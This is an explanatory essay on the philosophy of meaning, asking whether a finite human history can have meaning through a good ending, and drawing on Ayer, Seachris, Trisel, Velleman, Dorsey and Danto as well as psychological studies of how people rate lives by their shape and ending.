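# Whether a finite human history can have meaning through a good ending, and what that implies for human extinction

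## What does it mean to ask whether human history has meaning?

Humanity will almost certainly end, and philosophers disagree about what that implies for the meaning of human history. Some hold that the end makes everything before it pointless, since no trace of anything people did or made will survive. Others hold that a history can end and still have been worth having, and that it might even end well, as a long life or a novel can. The dispute bears on how bad human extinction would be, because anyone who thinks a history can end well or badly has a reason to care about how humanity ends as well as when.

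Few people dispute that human history will end. Trisel (2016), in *Human Extinction, Narrative Ending, and Meaning of Life*, cites an estimate that 99.9 per cent of all the species that have ever existed are already extinct. People disagree about what this implies for meaning, and often the same person feels pulled both ways. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2017) describes two conflicting intuitions. It seems preposterous that something that happens long after everyone now alive is gone could affect the meaning of present lives. Yet the thought that nothing anyone does will have made any difference in the long run leaves people wondering why they bother. That worry rests on what Seachris (2010), in *Death, futility, and the proleptic power of narrative ending*, calls the staying-power intuition, or "Diamonds are forever", which is roughly the idea that things that truly matter last.

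### Meaning in life and the meaning of human history

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life: Contemporary Analytic Perspectives* lists five things that "life" can stand for in "the meaning of life", among them one person's life, humanity as a whole, and everything that exists in space and time. The most important distinction is the one philosophers usually draw between meaning *in* life and the meaning *of* life. Meaning *in* life is what makes an individual's life meaningful, such as achievement, love or understanding. The meaning *of* life, in the strict use that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) follows, is something that only the human species as a whole could have or lack. "The meaning of human history" is a plainer name for it.

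Whether individual lives have meaning is a separate question from whether humanity has a purpose. A nurse who spends forty years easing other people's pain has a meaningful life on almost any theory, even if humanity has no purpose. And if a god had made humanity for its own amusement, humanity would have a purpose even if many human lives had no meaning.

Most of the recent work concerns individuals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that comparatively few philosophers now ask about the point of humanity as such. One reason may be the common assumption that humanity could have a point only if a God created it for a purpose, though Tim Mulgan, Thaddeus Metz and Trisel have offered accounts that do without such a God. The encyclopedia also says it is "quite under-explored" whether a people, a nation or an organisation could have a meaning beyond the meaning in its members'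 lives. Anyone who asks about humanity as a whole therefore has little theory to draw on about how any group could be meaningful.

"Meaning" also has more than one sense. In ordinary speech, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers making sense, having a purpose, and having significance or value. Applied to human history, these senses raise the questions of whether it is coherent enough that someone who knew all of it could say what it was about, whether it had a purpose, and whether it mattered. A history that served no purpose might still contain a great deal of value, and a history that a scholar could fully explain might have been a catastrophe. Much of the confusion about extinction comes from conflating these questions, for instance by concluding that humanity had no value because it had no purpose.

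### Ayer's doubt

The British logical positivist A. J. Ayer thought it made no sense to ask whether humanity as a whole has meaning. (Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if some possible experience would bear on its truth.) Ayer granted that an individual person can have a purpose, but asked in 1947, "how can life in general be said to have any meaning?" (quoted in Trisel).

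Tartaglia's *Ayer and the Meaning of Life* reconstructs Ayer's argument that the question of life's meaning has no possible answer. A person's activities have meaning for her because she intends to bring something about, so life in general would have a meaning only if all events were tending towards some specifiable end. Ayer saw no good reason to believe that they are. Even if they were, he added, human beings would not have chosen that end, so it would be arbitrary from their point of view. Learning where events are heading would give them a description of human existence, not the justification they wanted. A divine plan would not help either. Either God has built the plan into the world, in which case people carry it out whatever they do, or they are free to ignore it, in which case they have no reason to conform "unless we independently judge it to be good". Ayer concluded that nobody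 should regret the lack of an answer, since it is foolish to cry for what is logically impossible.

Tartaglia's main objection is a good one. Ayer assumes that people must choose the meaning of life for themselves, but people who ask what it is are trying to find something out, and they think they could get it wrong. It makes no sense to ask where the cat is while insisting that the answer must be your own choice. If someone can live at odds with the meaning of life by mistake, something other than her own choice determines what that meaning is. Ayer himself later dropped the charge that the question is nonsense. In his last broadcast interview he answered it negatively, saying that life has no meaning "independent of the meaning one is able to give it".

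Ayer's point about divine plans is harder to dismiss. Tartaglia replies that people defer to human experts they do not fully understand, and that they would sensibly defer to gods who plainly knew more than they did. But people defer to experts largely because they believe the experts have got something right, so the main reason to defer to a divine plan still seems to be that the plan is good. In any case, Ayer's argument concerns only purpose. Human history could matter, or come to a satisfying end, without all events tending towards one goal.

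### Three senses of "ending"

Seachris separates three things that people mean by an ending, and Trisel, who sets them out, takes them over.

*Termination* is stopping. A race has ended, in this sense, when the last runner is in.

*Telos* is Greek for an end or goal, the purpose towards which something moves. The telos of medical training is to produce competent doctors, and it has that purpose from the first day, years before the training finishes. Seachris gives the example of the religious claim that the end of creation is to glorify God. Trisel divides telos into adopting a goal, striving for it and achieving it, and he points out that only achieving it gives people a settled position from which to judge the whole.

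*Closure* is the resolution of the conflicts or questions that a story has raised. A detective story reaches closure when the reader learns who committed the crime. Trisel borrows a fuller account from the philosopher Noël Carroll, who says closure gives an audience the sense that the central questions have been answered and that the story is ending at the right moment.

A story can terminate without closure, stopping before anything is resolved. Charles Dickens died in 1870 with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* about half written, so the reader never finds out what happened to Drood. The Christian story, as Seachris tells it, has closure without termination, because pain and sorrow cease for good in the new heavens and new earth but life goes on forever. Reaching a goal does not guarantee closure either. A football team can win the cup it has chased for ten years while a bitter feud among its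 players remains unresolved.

Closure can also be unwelcome. Seachris allows that a horror story may leave its audience with a settled attitude of shuddering or despair. A good ending must therefore provide closure and also resolve the conflicts in a way that is worth wanting.

Humanity will almost certainly end, but it is less certain that its history has a goal or will reach a resolution. An asteroid that wiped out humanity next year would stop its history with wars unsettled and most scientific questions open. That history would stop just as completely if people settled those wars and questions first and then died out gently. Much of the debate is about whether the fact that humanity will end implies that its history lacks a goal and a resolution. Seachris suggests that a godless universe supplies neither, while Trisel thinks that human beings could bring about a resolution themselves.

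### Narrative and meta-narrative

When we speak of closure, we treat human history as something like a story. Trisel uses a definition from literary theory, on which a narrative consists of one or more events and a representation of them. The Black Death was a sequence of events. A chronicle that connects the arrival of the ships to the deaths, and the deaths to the labour shortage that followed, is a narrative of it. Two historians can write different narratives of the same plague and stop at different points, which raises the question of whether closure belongs to the events or to the telling.

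A meta-narrative is a global story that includes and explains smaller ones. Christian theism is the standard example. A believer can fit a war, a conversion or a death in the family into a story that runs from creation to redemption. Seachris also treats naturalism as a meta-narrative, with a beginning in physics and an end in dissolution, but he concedes that it is a narrative only in a loose sense. It has no equivalent of the Christian scriptures, which themselves tell a redemptive story of the cosmos. Other thinkers distrust meta-narratives altogether. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard defined the postmodern condition as "incredulity toward metanarratives".

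Trisel assumes for the sake of argument that naturalism is a meta-narrative. If it is not one, he writes, it probably makes no sense to say that humanity has a good or a bad ending, although humanity could still be meaningful. He may concede too much, because a story about one species need not be a story about everything. Human beings could resolve a conflict that has run through their history, such as the conflict over slavery, whether or not any single account covers the universe.

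Seachris gives narrative a still larger role. In his dissertation, *Theism, Naturalism, and Narrative*, he argues that "What is the meaning of life?" is a request for a narrative of the world that deals with what concerns human beings most. Most philosophers in the field prefer what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the amalgam approach, on which the question stands in for many separate ones about purpose, value, suffering and destiny. Endings matter on either reading, because how things will end is among the things people want to know.

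### Two senses of "naturalism"

The word "naturalism" blurs together two separate questions. The first is whether the world contains a God, an immortal soul or a cosmic purpose. The second is whether facts about what is good are the kind of facts that science studies.

A supernaturalist view of meaning makes it depend on God or a soul, while a naturalist view relies on no God, soul or cosmic purpose. A person can hold either view about what meaning requires without believing that the requirement is met. Albert Camus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, accepted that meaning would need God and denied that God exists. Seachris calls people in this position pessimistic naturalists. They agree with most theists that meaning requires God, and conclude that life has no meaning. Optimistic naturalists, who are the majority today, reject the premise that meaning requires God. A cosmic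 purpose need not come from a personal God. Hepburn (2008), in *Questions about the Meaning of Life*, first published in 1966, lists a "comprehensive divine plan" and an "intelligible cosmic process with a 'telos'" as separate things that people have thought life needs in order to have meaning.

Whether a view is naturalist about value is a separate question from whether it is naturalist about meaning. Suppose two atheists agree that it was good to discover the structure of DNA. One thinks that its goodness consists in natural facts, such as the diseases it has helped doctors to treat or the curiosity it satisfied. The other thinks that its goodness is a further fact, as real as the others, which no experiment could detect. This makes her a non-naturalist about value, but her view of meaning is still naturalist on the definition above, because it appeals to no God, soul or cosmic purpose.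 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "naturalist" more narrowly, for theories on which the physical world is enough for meaning, so it puts her view in a separate category, which it says philosophers have given little attention.

Value non-naturalists reject God but still believe in value. Some people argue that nothing has value without God, and that a history without value cannot end well, but this argument needs a further premise to count against value non-naturalists. Trisel relies on goods that are both objective and natural. He admits that his account would fail if there were no objective values, but it is hard to see why it would fail if those values were not natural facts.

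### Where the debate came from

The worry that life has no meaning is older than the phrase "the meaning of life". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life: Early Continental and Analytic Perspectives*, the phrase first appeared in English in Thomas Carlyle's *Sartor Resartus* in 1834, when fewer people could take the Christian answer for granted. Bertrand Russell gave the worry about extinction its best-known form early in the twentieth century, in his essay *A Free Man's Worship*. In a passage that Trisel quotes, Russell wrote that all human achievement must finish "beneath the debris of a universe in ruins", and that people could build their lives safely only on "unyielding despair". In 1978, Jonathan Bennett remarked that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, and Knutzen has since developed this thought into an argument about unfinished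 projects. In a 2011 paper in *Religious Studies*, Seachris proposed that people find a godless universe futile partly because they give endings such great weight when they judge a whole story. Trisel replied in 2016 that humanity could have a good ending without God, by coming to accept its own limits. The debate over the narrative approach continues in Szymichowski's *Beyond proper fit* (2026), which examines Seachris's claim that meaning arises when the questions that matter most to people fit together within one coherent explanation.

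## Does the order of events change how good a life is?

The idea that a good ending could redeem a bad history builds on the claim that the order of good and bad events affects how good a single life is. Suppose two people each live through four periods of equal length. In life A, the person's well-being (how well things are going for her) is 2 in the first period and then rises to 4, 6 and 8. In life B, it starts at 8 and falls to 6, 4 and 2. Both lives total 20, so they are equally good if a life's value is the sum of the well-being in it. Yet many people would rather have lived A. They think a life's value depends on its shape, meaning the order and connection of its good and bad periods, as well as on the total.

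If a life's value is only the sum of its periods, then when a rising life and a falling life have equal totals, any improvement to the falling one makes it the better life. If B's last period had been at 3 instead of 2, for example, B would total 21 and would be better than A. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Dale Dorsey quotes in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), gives an example with five periods of twenty years. One life rises through levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other falls through the same levels. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, it would have the higher total and so count as better than the rising one.

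The preference for A is much older than this debate. The German philosopher Franz Brentano thought a process that goes from bad to good was preferable to one that goes from good to bad, even when the sum of goods is the same. He called this principle *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm later adopted it as an example of a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. As Antti Kauppinen remarks in *Meaningfulness and Time* (2012), Brentano defended the principle only by appealing to intuition.

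### Velleman's case against adding up

David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the well-being in a life is not simply the sum of the well-being in its moments. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins blissfully and slides into disaster and a miserable old age. Even if every moment in one life matched a moment of equal well-being in the other, he thinks, most people would call the rising life better. He thinks this preference is plainly reasonable, even if it is mistaken, and it could not be reasonable if well-being simply added up.

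Velleman also objects that if a life's value were the sum of its periods, early happiness would guarantee a minimum value for the whole life. Halfway through, B has 14 units and A has 6. If no period can fall below zero, B can no longer end with less than 14, and if no period can rise above 10, A can no longer end with more than 26. But people who have read the first few chapters of a biography think they know how well the childhood went, not the limits of how good the whole life could be. A defender of addition could reply that a happy childhood is worth having whatever comes later. Velleman can agree that it was good for the child at the time, because he denies only that it fixes part of the value of the whole life.

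His explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, that is, their role in the story of the life. Suppose a woman falls gravely ill and her friends urge her to learn something from it. If lessons simply added to a running total, one drawn from the illness would be worth no more than an equally good one from a book, and she could sensibly answer that she would rather read. Most people think she would be missing something. If she learns from the illness, it is no longer a complete loss, even though she suffered just as much.

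Velleman's second example is a couple whose first ten years of marriage are unhappy. In one version, the marriage then matures into a happy one. In the other, they divorce, each quickly finds happiness with someone else, and they see the first ten years as wasted. Velleman thinks the first version is a better life, even if the two are equally pleasant day by day, because the bad years became the foundation of the good ones.

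Velleman concludes that each person has two separate sets of interests, one in being well off at particular moments and one in having a good life as a whole. No formula that takes in only the amounts of momentary well-being and their order could work out the value of the whole, because it would leave out how the events are connected. He adds that some turns of plot may be so bad that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for them. (In later work he linked the power of stories to the way they resolve emotion.)

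### Slope, timing and connection

A person who prefers A might think that the upward slope is good in itself. Joshua Glasgow, whom Dorsey discusses, argues that losing well-being is bad over and above having less of it. On this view, B is worse because it contains three losses of 2 units each, while A contains none. Michael Slote instead thinks that goods count for more when they come late in life. If the four periods carry weights of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, life A scores 24 and life B scores 22.

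Velleman doubts that timing itself explains why order matters. He suggests that a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, would probably be indifferent. The politician would care a great deal if he learned that the early success came just before a collapse, or that the late one came after a long climb. Weighting periods by when they occur also fails to capture the thought that a ruined life stays ruined, because a good enough start can always make up for a bad ending. If B's first period were 11 instead of 8, B would score 25 and overtake A.

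These explanations differ from Velleman's own in what they imply about the following case. Two people both have exactly the numbers in life A, and both spend the first three periods struggling in politics. In the last period, one wins high office, while the other wins the lottery, retires and travels round the world. The slope and timing are identical, so if nothing else matters, the two lives are equally good. Velleman thinks the life that ends in high office is better, because the election win turns the years of struggle into a good investment, while the lottery win makes them superfluous.

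Kauppinen goes further and describes a falling life that he thinks is better than a rising one. He imagines four lives, two rising and two falling. He stipulates that the rising lives match each other in well-being and that the falling lives are their mirror images.

| Life | Direction | What happens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Work | Rising | Maria, from a poor and troubled family, studies at night and becomes a leading scientist | 1 |
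| Noble Failure | Falling | Joan, a rich and gifted doctor, founds a clinic for the poor, which soldiers destroy | 2 |
| Sheer Luck | Rising | James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after two drug dealers shoot each other | 3 |
| Deterioration | Falling | Harry, an idle heir, loses his allowance and ends up as a night janitor | 4 |

If slope mattered most, Sheer Luck would be a better life than Noble Failure. Kauppinen's opposite ranking is plausible, but Joan is also a far better person than James, who pockets the drug money and spends it on nightlife. Readers may therefore be ranking the lives by how much they approve of each person. The election and the lottery are a better test, because buying a lottery ticket isn't a vice.

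Dorsey thinks an upward slope has value only as a sign. It often shows that someone's long-term projects succeeded, and the success is what makes the life better. He compares Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who won his greatest victory in his seventies, with John Riggins, a running back in American football whose best moment came at 33. McKeon's life probably rose and Riggins's probably fell, but Dorsey doesn't think this is a reason to prefer McKeon's. Managers tend to peak late and running backs early, and both men achieved what they set out to do.

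Two of Dorsey's other cases are meant to isolate the effect of the slope. In the first, a man enjoys himself on Friday, drinks too much and feels ill on Saturday and Sunday. Dorsey says the weekend would have been no better if he had been ill on Friday and Saturday and enjoyed himself on Sunday. This is weak evidence, because a slope that lasts three days might matter too little for anyone to notice, and Glasgow accepts that the second weekend is slightly better. In the other case, a machine gives two people nothing but bare sensory pleasure all their lives, increasing the dose for one and decreasing it for the other. It is hard to see why the first person's life would be better. If it is no better, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 do not make A better than B, and people prefer A because they imagine a story behind the numbers.

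### Is the rising life better, or only more meaningful?

Kauppinen's explanation is that lives like Maria's are more meaningful. He thinks a life is meaningful to the extent that it is appropriate for the person to feel fulfilled by it and for others to admire it. This depends on how valuable the person's goals are, how far they stretch her abilities, how easily someone else could have taken her place, and how likely she is to succeed. Over a whole life, it also depends on whether earlier efforts make later ones more successful. Maria's night classes led to the laboratory job, which led to her discoveries. James's later good fortune came from happening to be in the right car park, not from his years as a janitor.

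A defender of addition could accept this and say that A and B contain the same well-being and are equally good for the people who live them, but that A is more meaningful. Velleman himself thinks a life can be meaningful without being especially good for the person who lives it. Kauppinen rejects this separation because he treats meaning as a neglected part of well-being. He imagines that the young doctor Ernesto Guevara had stayed in Buenos Aires, opened a lucrative practice and died comfortably at 45, instead of becoming a revolutionary and dying violently in his thirties. The comfortable life might have held more pleasure and more satisfied desires, but Kauppinen thinks Guevara could still have had reason to choose the revolutionary life for his own sake.

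Whether he is right depends on whether people want meaning for themselves or only admire it in others. Most people would be sorry, for their own sake, to learn on their deathbed that everything they had worked for had come to nothing, even if they had enjoyed the work. This suggests meaning is at least partly a benefit to the person who has it. Ordinary judgements about meaning also fit Kauppinen's account. *What makes a life meaningful?*, a study of how people attribute meaning to others' lives, found that people consider what a life contains, how its elements are ordered and whether it forms a coherent whole. It also found that morality strongly influences these judgements, which supports the suspicion about Joan and James.

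### The charge of smuggling

Defenders of addition say that people who prefer A are counting some feelings twice. Those people imagine that the person in A feels hopeful and then proud, and that the person in B feels regret as life gets worse. But these feelings are part of how well someone is doing at a given time, so the numbers should already include them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Kauppinen cites, treats all effects of order this way. Tennis before lunch is better than tennis after lunch because playing on a full stomach is unpleasant, and once the score for the tennis reflects that discomfort, the order makes no further difference.

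Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* sets out another version of the charge, the hedonist's complaint that people judge the two lives from the point they have reached in their own. Someone in middle age looks ahead to the second half, where A has 14 units and B has 6, and forgets that the question was about the whole life.

Velleman replies that people would explain their preference by saying that a life that improves is better than one that declines, not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. This is weak evidence, because people are often wrong about where their preferences come from.

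Dorsey uses a better example. He compares O. J. Simpson, who fell from fame to prison, with an invented mirror image called J. O. Nospmis, who leaves prison and becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Suppose Simpson does not mind that he used to be famous and is unhappy only because he is now in jail. Dorsey still thinks Nospmis's life has something good about it that Simpson's lacks.

The election and lottery cases also help, since both politicians have the same second half and the reader's age cannot explain a preference between them. But a reader might still be crediting the election winner with a pride that the lottery winner lacks, and nobody can check whether the reader has set that pride aside. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, would say that the pride is the only difference that matters. He thinks we should judge a life by adding the good and subtracting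 the bad, and that narrative matters only when it affects someone's experience. He and Velleman would disagree about a case in which the person never finds out how the story ended.

### Can addition make room for connections?

Dorsey shows how someone can accept nearly everything Velleman says about effort and reward and still value a life by adding up the well-being in each period. Velleman assumes that what happens in a period fixes the well-being in it, so any value in the connections between periods has to belong to the life as a whole. Dorsey lets those connections change what each period is worth. If a man wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and somehow wins the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best college player in American football, the moment is worth less to him than to a player who has trained for it for years. Similarly, if the success at the end of life A is hard-earned,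 its last period might be worth 10 instead of 8. The total is then 22, and addition gives the answer that people wanted.

Velleman would object that how well someone is doing now depends only on the present. We don't say that a man's miserable childhood was not so bad after all because his hopes came true at fifty. This is a good objection to the view that later events can change how well someone was doing earlier, which Dorsey accepts when he says that Simpson's Heisman win was worth less because of his later disgrace. The objection is weaker against the view that past effort can make present success more valuable.

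Hersch and Weltman (2022) defend a similar position, which they call well-being atomism. They argue that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, but that a good enough account of those moments can capture what critics of adding up moments care about. Stephen Campbell's *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015) also argues that the shape of a life gives no reason to believe in a kind of value that belongs to no particular time.

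Dorsey admits that his method and Velleman's can rank every pair of lives in the same order, so their disagreement is mostly about how to count value. But it does show that the original example is ambiguous, because the numbers for A and B might or might not already include the value of earned success. If they do, Dorsey should say that the lives are equally good. If they don't, the equal totals leave out something that matters. The substantive question in either case is whether the connections between events can make a life better, and someone who thinks a life's value is a sum can still say yes.

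### Strawson's objection

Galen Strawson attacked the whole approach in *Against Narrativity* (2004), rejecting both the claim that people normally experience their lives as a story and the claim that they need to do so to live well. He reports that he has no sense of his life as a narrative. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future, from Episodic people like himself, who do not. He says that Episodic people can live perfectly well, and that telling stories about yourself may make you understand yourself less, since each retelling tends to alter the facts. He suspects that philosophers who recommend seeing life as a story are generalising from their own temperament.

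Much of this does not count against Velleman and Kauppinen, because their claims are about how the events of a life are connected, which does not depend on whether anyone narrates them. A chemist who never thinks about her past may still have spent ten years on a vaccine that works, and those years were not wasted. Strawson himself allows that the past can shape the present without anyone recalling it, as a musician's hours of practice shape how she plays.

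But Velleman's view is more open to objection than this suggests, because he thinks nothing can be good for a creature that is unable to care about it. He therefore thinks a cow's life can contain good moments, but their order cannot make the life better or worse for the cow. An Episodic person is able to care about the order of events in her life but doesn't, and Velleman requires only the ability. Strawson could fairly ask why the ability is enough, since stamp collecting isn't good for someone now just because she could come to care about stamps.

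Donald Bruckner argues in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction* that a life's shape has value for a person only if she wants it, so A could be better than B for one person and no better for another. Dorsey objects that Nospmis's recovery would count in her life's favour even if she had never wanted her life to have an upward slope. But she did want to leave prison and become a good coach. Most people, including those who never think about the shape of their lives, want things that take years to achieve, and Velleman's examples of effort and reward may require only that.

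### How people rate whole lives

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies on how a life's ending affects people's ratings of it. One described an invented woman, Jen, who never married and had no children. According to LitCharts' guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, some versions said she was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash at 30 or 60. Others added five years that were pleasant but less so than before, so she died at 35 or 65. The researchers asked how much total happiness she had experienced. Doubling her life from 30 years to 60 made no difference to the answers.

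Adding the five pleasant years made Jen's life look worse. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They also found the reverse. People rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had extra years that were still bad, but less so. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect.

Kahneman's explanation, according to Margin Notes' summary of his chapter *Life as a Story*, is that people average a life's years when they should add them up. If Jen lives 30 years at level 9, her total is 270. Five more years at level 6 raise the total to 300 but lower the average from 9 to about 8.6. Averaging cannot explain why anyone prefers A to B, though, since both lives average 5. It also cannot explain the researchers' finding that moderately intense years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at the end, because the average is the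 same wherever the years fall. People must also be giving extra weight to the end, which favors A because it ends at 8 and B ends at 2.

The result for Jen is poor evidence about value. Adding five pleasant years to a life cannot reduce its total happiness, so people who answered as if it had were making a mistake. The lower ratings are also hard to defend as judgements about how desirable her life was. Velleman thinks that a person can rationally be willing to die with some good weeks or months still to come, if that would make a better ending. But nothing in Jen's extra years spoils a project or wastes an effort, so his theory gives no reason to think that they harmed her, and it would be strange to advise a healthy woman of 30 to refuse them. The ratings fell even though no important connection between events had changed, which suggests that some of the preference for A over B comes from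 the same habit of overweighting the end.

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, tested endings that come after death. They asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. The students gave his life an average of 86.0 for goodness. The average fell to 57.9 in a version where people learn after his death that the drug caused serious birth defects and did more harm than good. The rating for Jose, a political activist who dies in prison, rose from 24.6 to 46.1 when his country later honoured him as a hero.

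Kraut and Velleman disagree about cases like Alex's, because he never finds out about the birth defects. The students sided with Velleman. A second group rated how interesting each story would be as a book or film, and those ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the first group's ratings of how good the lives were, so the first group was not just favoring the more interesting stories.

However, the students also lowered their rating of the total happiness in Alex's life, from 84.8 to 71.7, although nothing that happened after his death could have made him less happy. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a bad ending may affect every judgement about a life, or that readers find it hard to ignore facts that Alex didn't know. Some students may also have understood "happiness" to mean more than what he felt. The shift in happiness was about half the size of the shift in goodness, so the same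 error could explain much of both shifts.

Even so, the judgement about Alex, unlike the one about Jen, rests on a reason that people can state and still believe after someone has shown them the arithmetic. He devoted his life to curing disease, and the discovery means that he failed. The judgements about the election and the lottery also rest on such reasons. Velleman holds that a person's life story may not end when she dies. How well Alex's life went would then depend partly on events that only later generations saw, which is one reason to ask whether a history made of many lives can have a shape too.

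## Why would an ending count for more than the middle?

Even if the order of events affects how good a life is, it takes a further argument to show that the last events matter most. Suppose a woman spends twenty-five years looking for a treatment for a rare disease, finds it at 55, and then spends twenty quiet years gardening. If effort and reward give her life a good shape, it already had that shape when she was 55. Someone who thinks order matters could even think that beginnings matter most, because childhood affects everything after it.

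*Tragic Life Endings and Covid-19 Policy*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that if a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, the last week should hardly affect it. One week is about one part in 4,000 of an eighty-year life. The essay denies that a life's value is a sum and compares the moments of a life to the elements of a story. But its reasons are that people want to learn from their mistakes and want their hard work to pay off. These are reasons to care about the week in which the work pays off, which may come long before the last one.

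### Seachris on the power of endings

Seachris accepts the usual explanation that a godless universe seems futile because it ends badly, but he thinks this leaves out why people care so much about how it ends. He argues that people treat the ending of any narrative as important simply because it is the ending. They do so because an ending has "proleptic power", meaning that it affects their emotional, aesthetic or moral response to everything that came before it as well as to the ending itself.

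The claim that endings matter is therefore separate from any judgment about a particular ending. Seachris notes that he could make the same claim about any meta-narrative. A Christian who expects redemption and an atheist who expects a dead universe can both judge the whole story by its ending, and they reach opposite verdicts because they expect different endings.

Critics can disagree with Seachris about either point. Trisel disputes the verdict, because he thinks humanity could end well without God. Paul Edwards, whom Seachris cites, objects to giving the end such importance at all, calling it a "curious and totally arbitrary preference of the future to the present". Edwards is wrong that the preference is for the future, since people who read about Cleopatra give great weight to how her life ended, though she has been dead for two thousand years. But he is right to ask for a reason, and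 Seachris doesn't claim to have given one. Seachris says that endings influence how people judge whole narratives, whether or not they should.

### The courtship

Seachris asks his readers to imagine a courtship that they know will end in a break-up. Suppose the couple spend a happy day at the seaside in June and part in December. An onlooker who knows they will part will find it painful to hear them joke that day about growing old together, but the couple are no less happy. Seachris himself thinks it unreasonable to say that happiness must last for ever to count as happiness.

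So foreknowledge changes what the onlooker feels but not what the couple feel. Whether the break-up changes anything else about June depends on why they part. If they part because she takes a job abroad, the day at the seaside was exactly what it seemed to be. If they part because he has been seeing someone else since May, something was wrong with that day, but it was his deceit, which the break-up only revealed. He was deceiving her in June whether or not they later parted.

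A break-up can also make a difference of its own. If the couple spent the summer saving for their wedding, the saving loses its point when they break up, because the wedding never takes place.

### How a later event can change an earlier one

The break-up in December can change how we describe the summer without changing what happened that summer. The American philosopher Arthur Danto showed why in the 1960s with what he called narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618."

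*What did Danto show?* describes Danto's thought experiment about an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down without error. In May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors and their secretary out of a castle window, which historians usually treat as the start of the Thirty Years War. The Chronicler could have recorded the fall in every detail. But neither the Chronicler nor anyone else in 1618 could have reported that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know that the fighting would go on until 1648. The philosopher Paul Roth makes the general point that people at a given time cannot know, or even state, everything that is true of that time.

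Nothing that happened in 1648 caused anything in 1618, and the three men would have fallen just as far if peace had come the next week. But a new description became true of what the nobles did, that it began a thirty-year war. In the same way, a woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter gives birth in another city, even if she is asleep at the time. The couple's saving became saving for a wedding that never took place, although the payments they made in the summer stayed the same.

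*What did Danto show?* distinguishes this from discovering something about the past that was already true. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. They didn't notice the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left around them, and Darwin recognised what they were only years later. The evidence was already there in 1831, whereas in 1618 there was not yet any fact about how long the war would last. The woman whose partner was deceiving her is like Darwin, because she missed something that was already there, while the couple saving for their wedding are like the people of 1618.

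Danto's point makes later events important, but not the last event in particular. Newton's birth, another of his examples, became the birth of a great scientist because of what Newton did as an adult, most famously the *Principia*, which he published in his forties. His death at 84 added little to the significance of his birth. The last event in a history is special in that no later event in the history can change its significance, but it does not follow that it changes the significance of earlier events more than other events do.

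An event can also change in significance without changing in value. *What did Danto show?* borrows an example from Daniel Dennett about a biological population that splits in two. Nobody can tell for many generations whether the split began a new species. If it did, biologists will have a more interesting description of the split, but hardly anyone would say that this made it a better event. The couple's wasted saving is worse than saving that leads to a wedding because they wanted something from it and did not get it. Danto's logic explains how such a loss is possible without backward causation, but the loss is bad because they failed.

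### Velleman on the last emotion

Danto's account does not explain why endings move people so strongly. Velleman's *Narrative Explanation* (2003) offers an explanation based on how emotions work. Velleman begins by asking what makes a series of events a story. Noël Carroll had proposed that the earlier events must be causally necessary for the later ones. For example, Aristarchus suggested in ancient Greece that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus reached the same idea many centuries later. Carroll thinks a report of the two discoveries is not a story if Aristarchus had no influence on Copernicus.

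Velleman replies with an example from Aristotle. A man murders Mitys of Argos, and later a statue of Mitys falls on the murderer and kills him. This is a good story even if the statue fell by accident. Velleman thinks it works because the murder makes the audience indignant and the murderer's death satisfies that indignation. In his view, a description of events is a story if it arouses emotions in its audience and resolves them.

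Only some emotions can resolve a story. Fear makes people run away, and it stops once they have escaped. Hope lasts until people learn whether they have got what they hoped for, then gives way to gratification or disappointment. Grief and gratification are more stable. They are responses to a permanent loss or a definite gain, and they do not drive people to do things that would end the emotion. A story can therefore begin with fear and resolve in grief, but it cannot resolve in fear. Velleman compares this to the critic Frank Kermode's example of a ticking clock, which people hear as "tick-tock", with the "tock" as an ending.

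The last emotion also includes the ones before it. At the end of a tragedy, the audience grieves over hopes it has had since the first act. Its grief is therefore about the whole story, whereas the fear it felt halfway through was about what might happen next. If Velleman is right, this explains the power that Seachris describes. If a director changed *Romeo and Juliet* so that Juliet woke a few minutes earlier and both lovers lived, the audience would feel differently about the balcony scene too. Cutting one of the nurse's speeches from the middle would have no such effect.

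Velleman also warns that people easily mistake a settled feeling for an understanding of what happened. Oedipus tries to escape the prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and in doing so fulfils it. The plot needs a chain of improbable coincidences, but audiences accept it because they know what it is like to bring about what they were trying to prevent. Similarly, someone who finishes a well-told history of a war may think she understands why it happened, when she has only worked out how she feels about it. Velleman thinks jurors can make the same mistake when a lawyer tells a good story.

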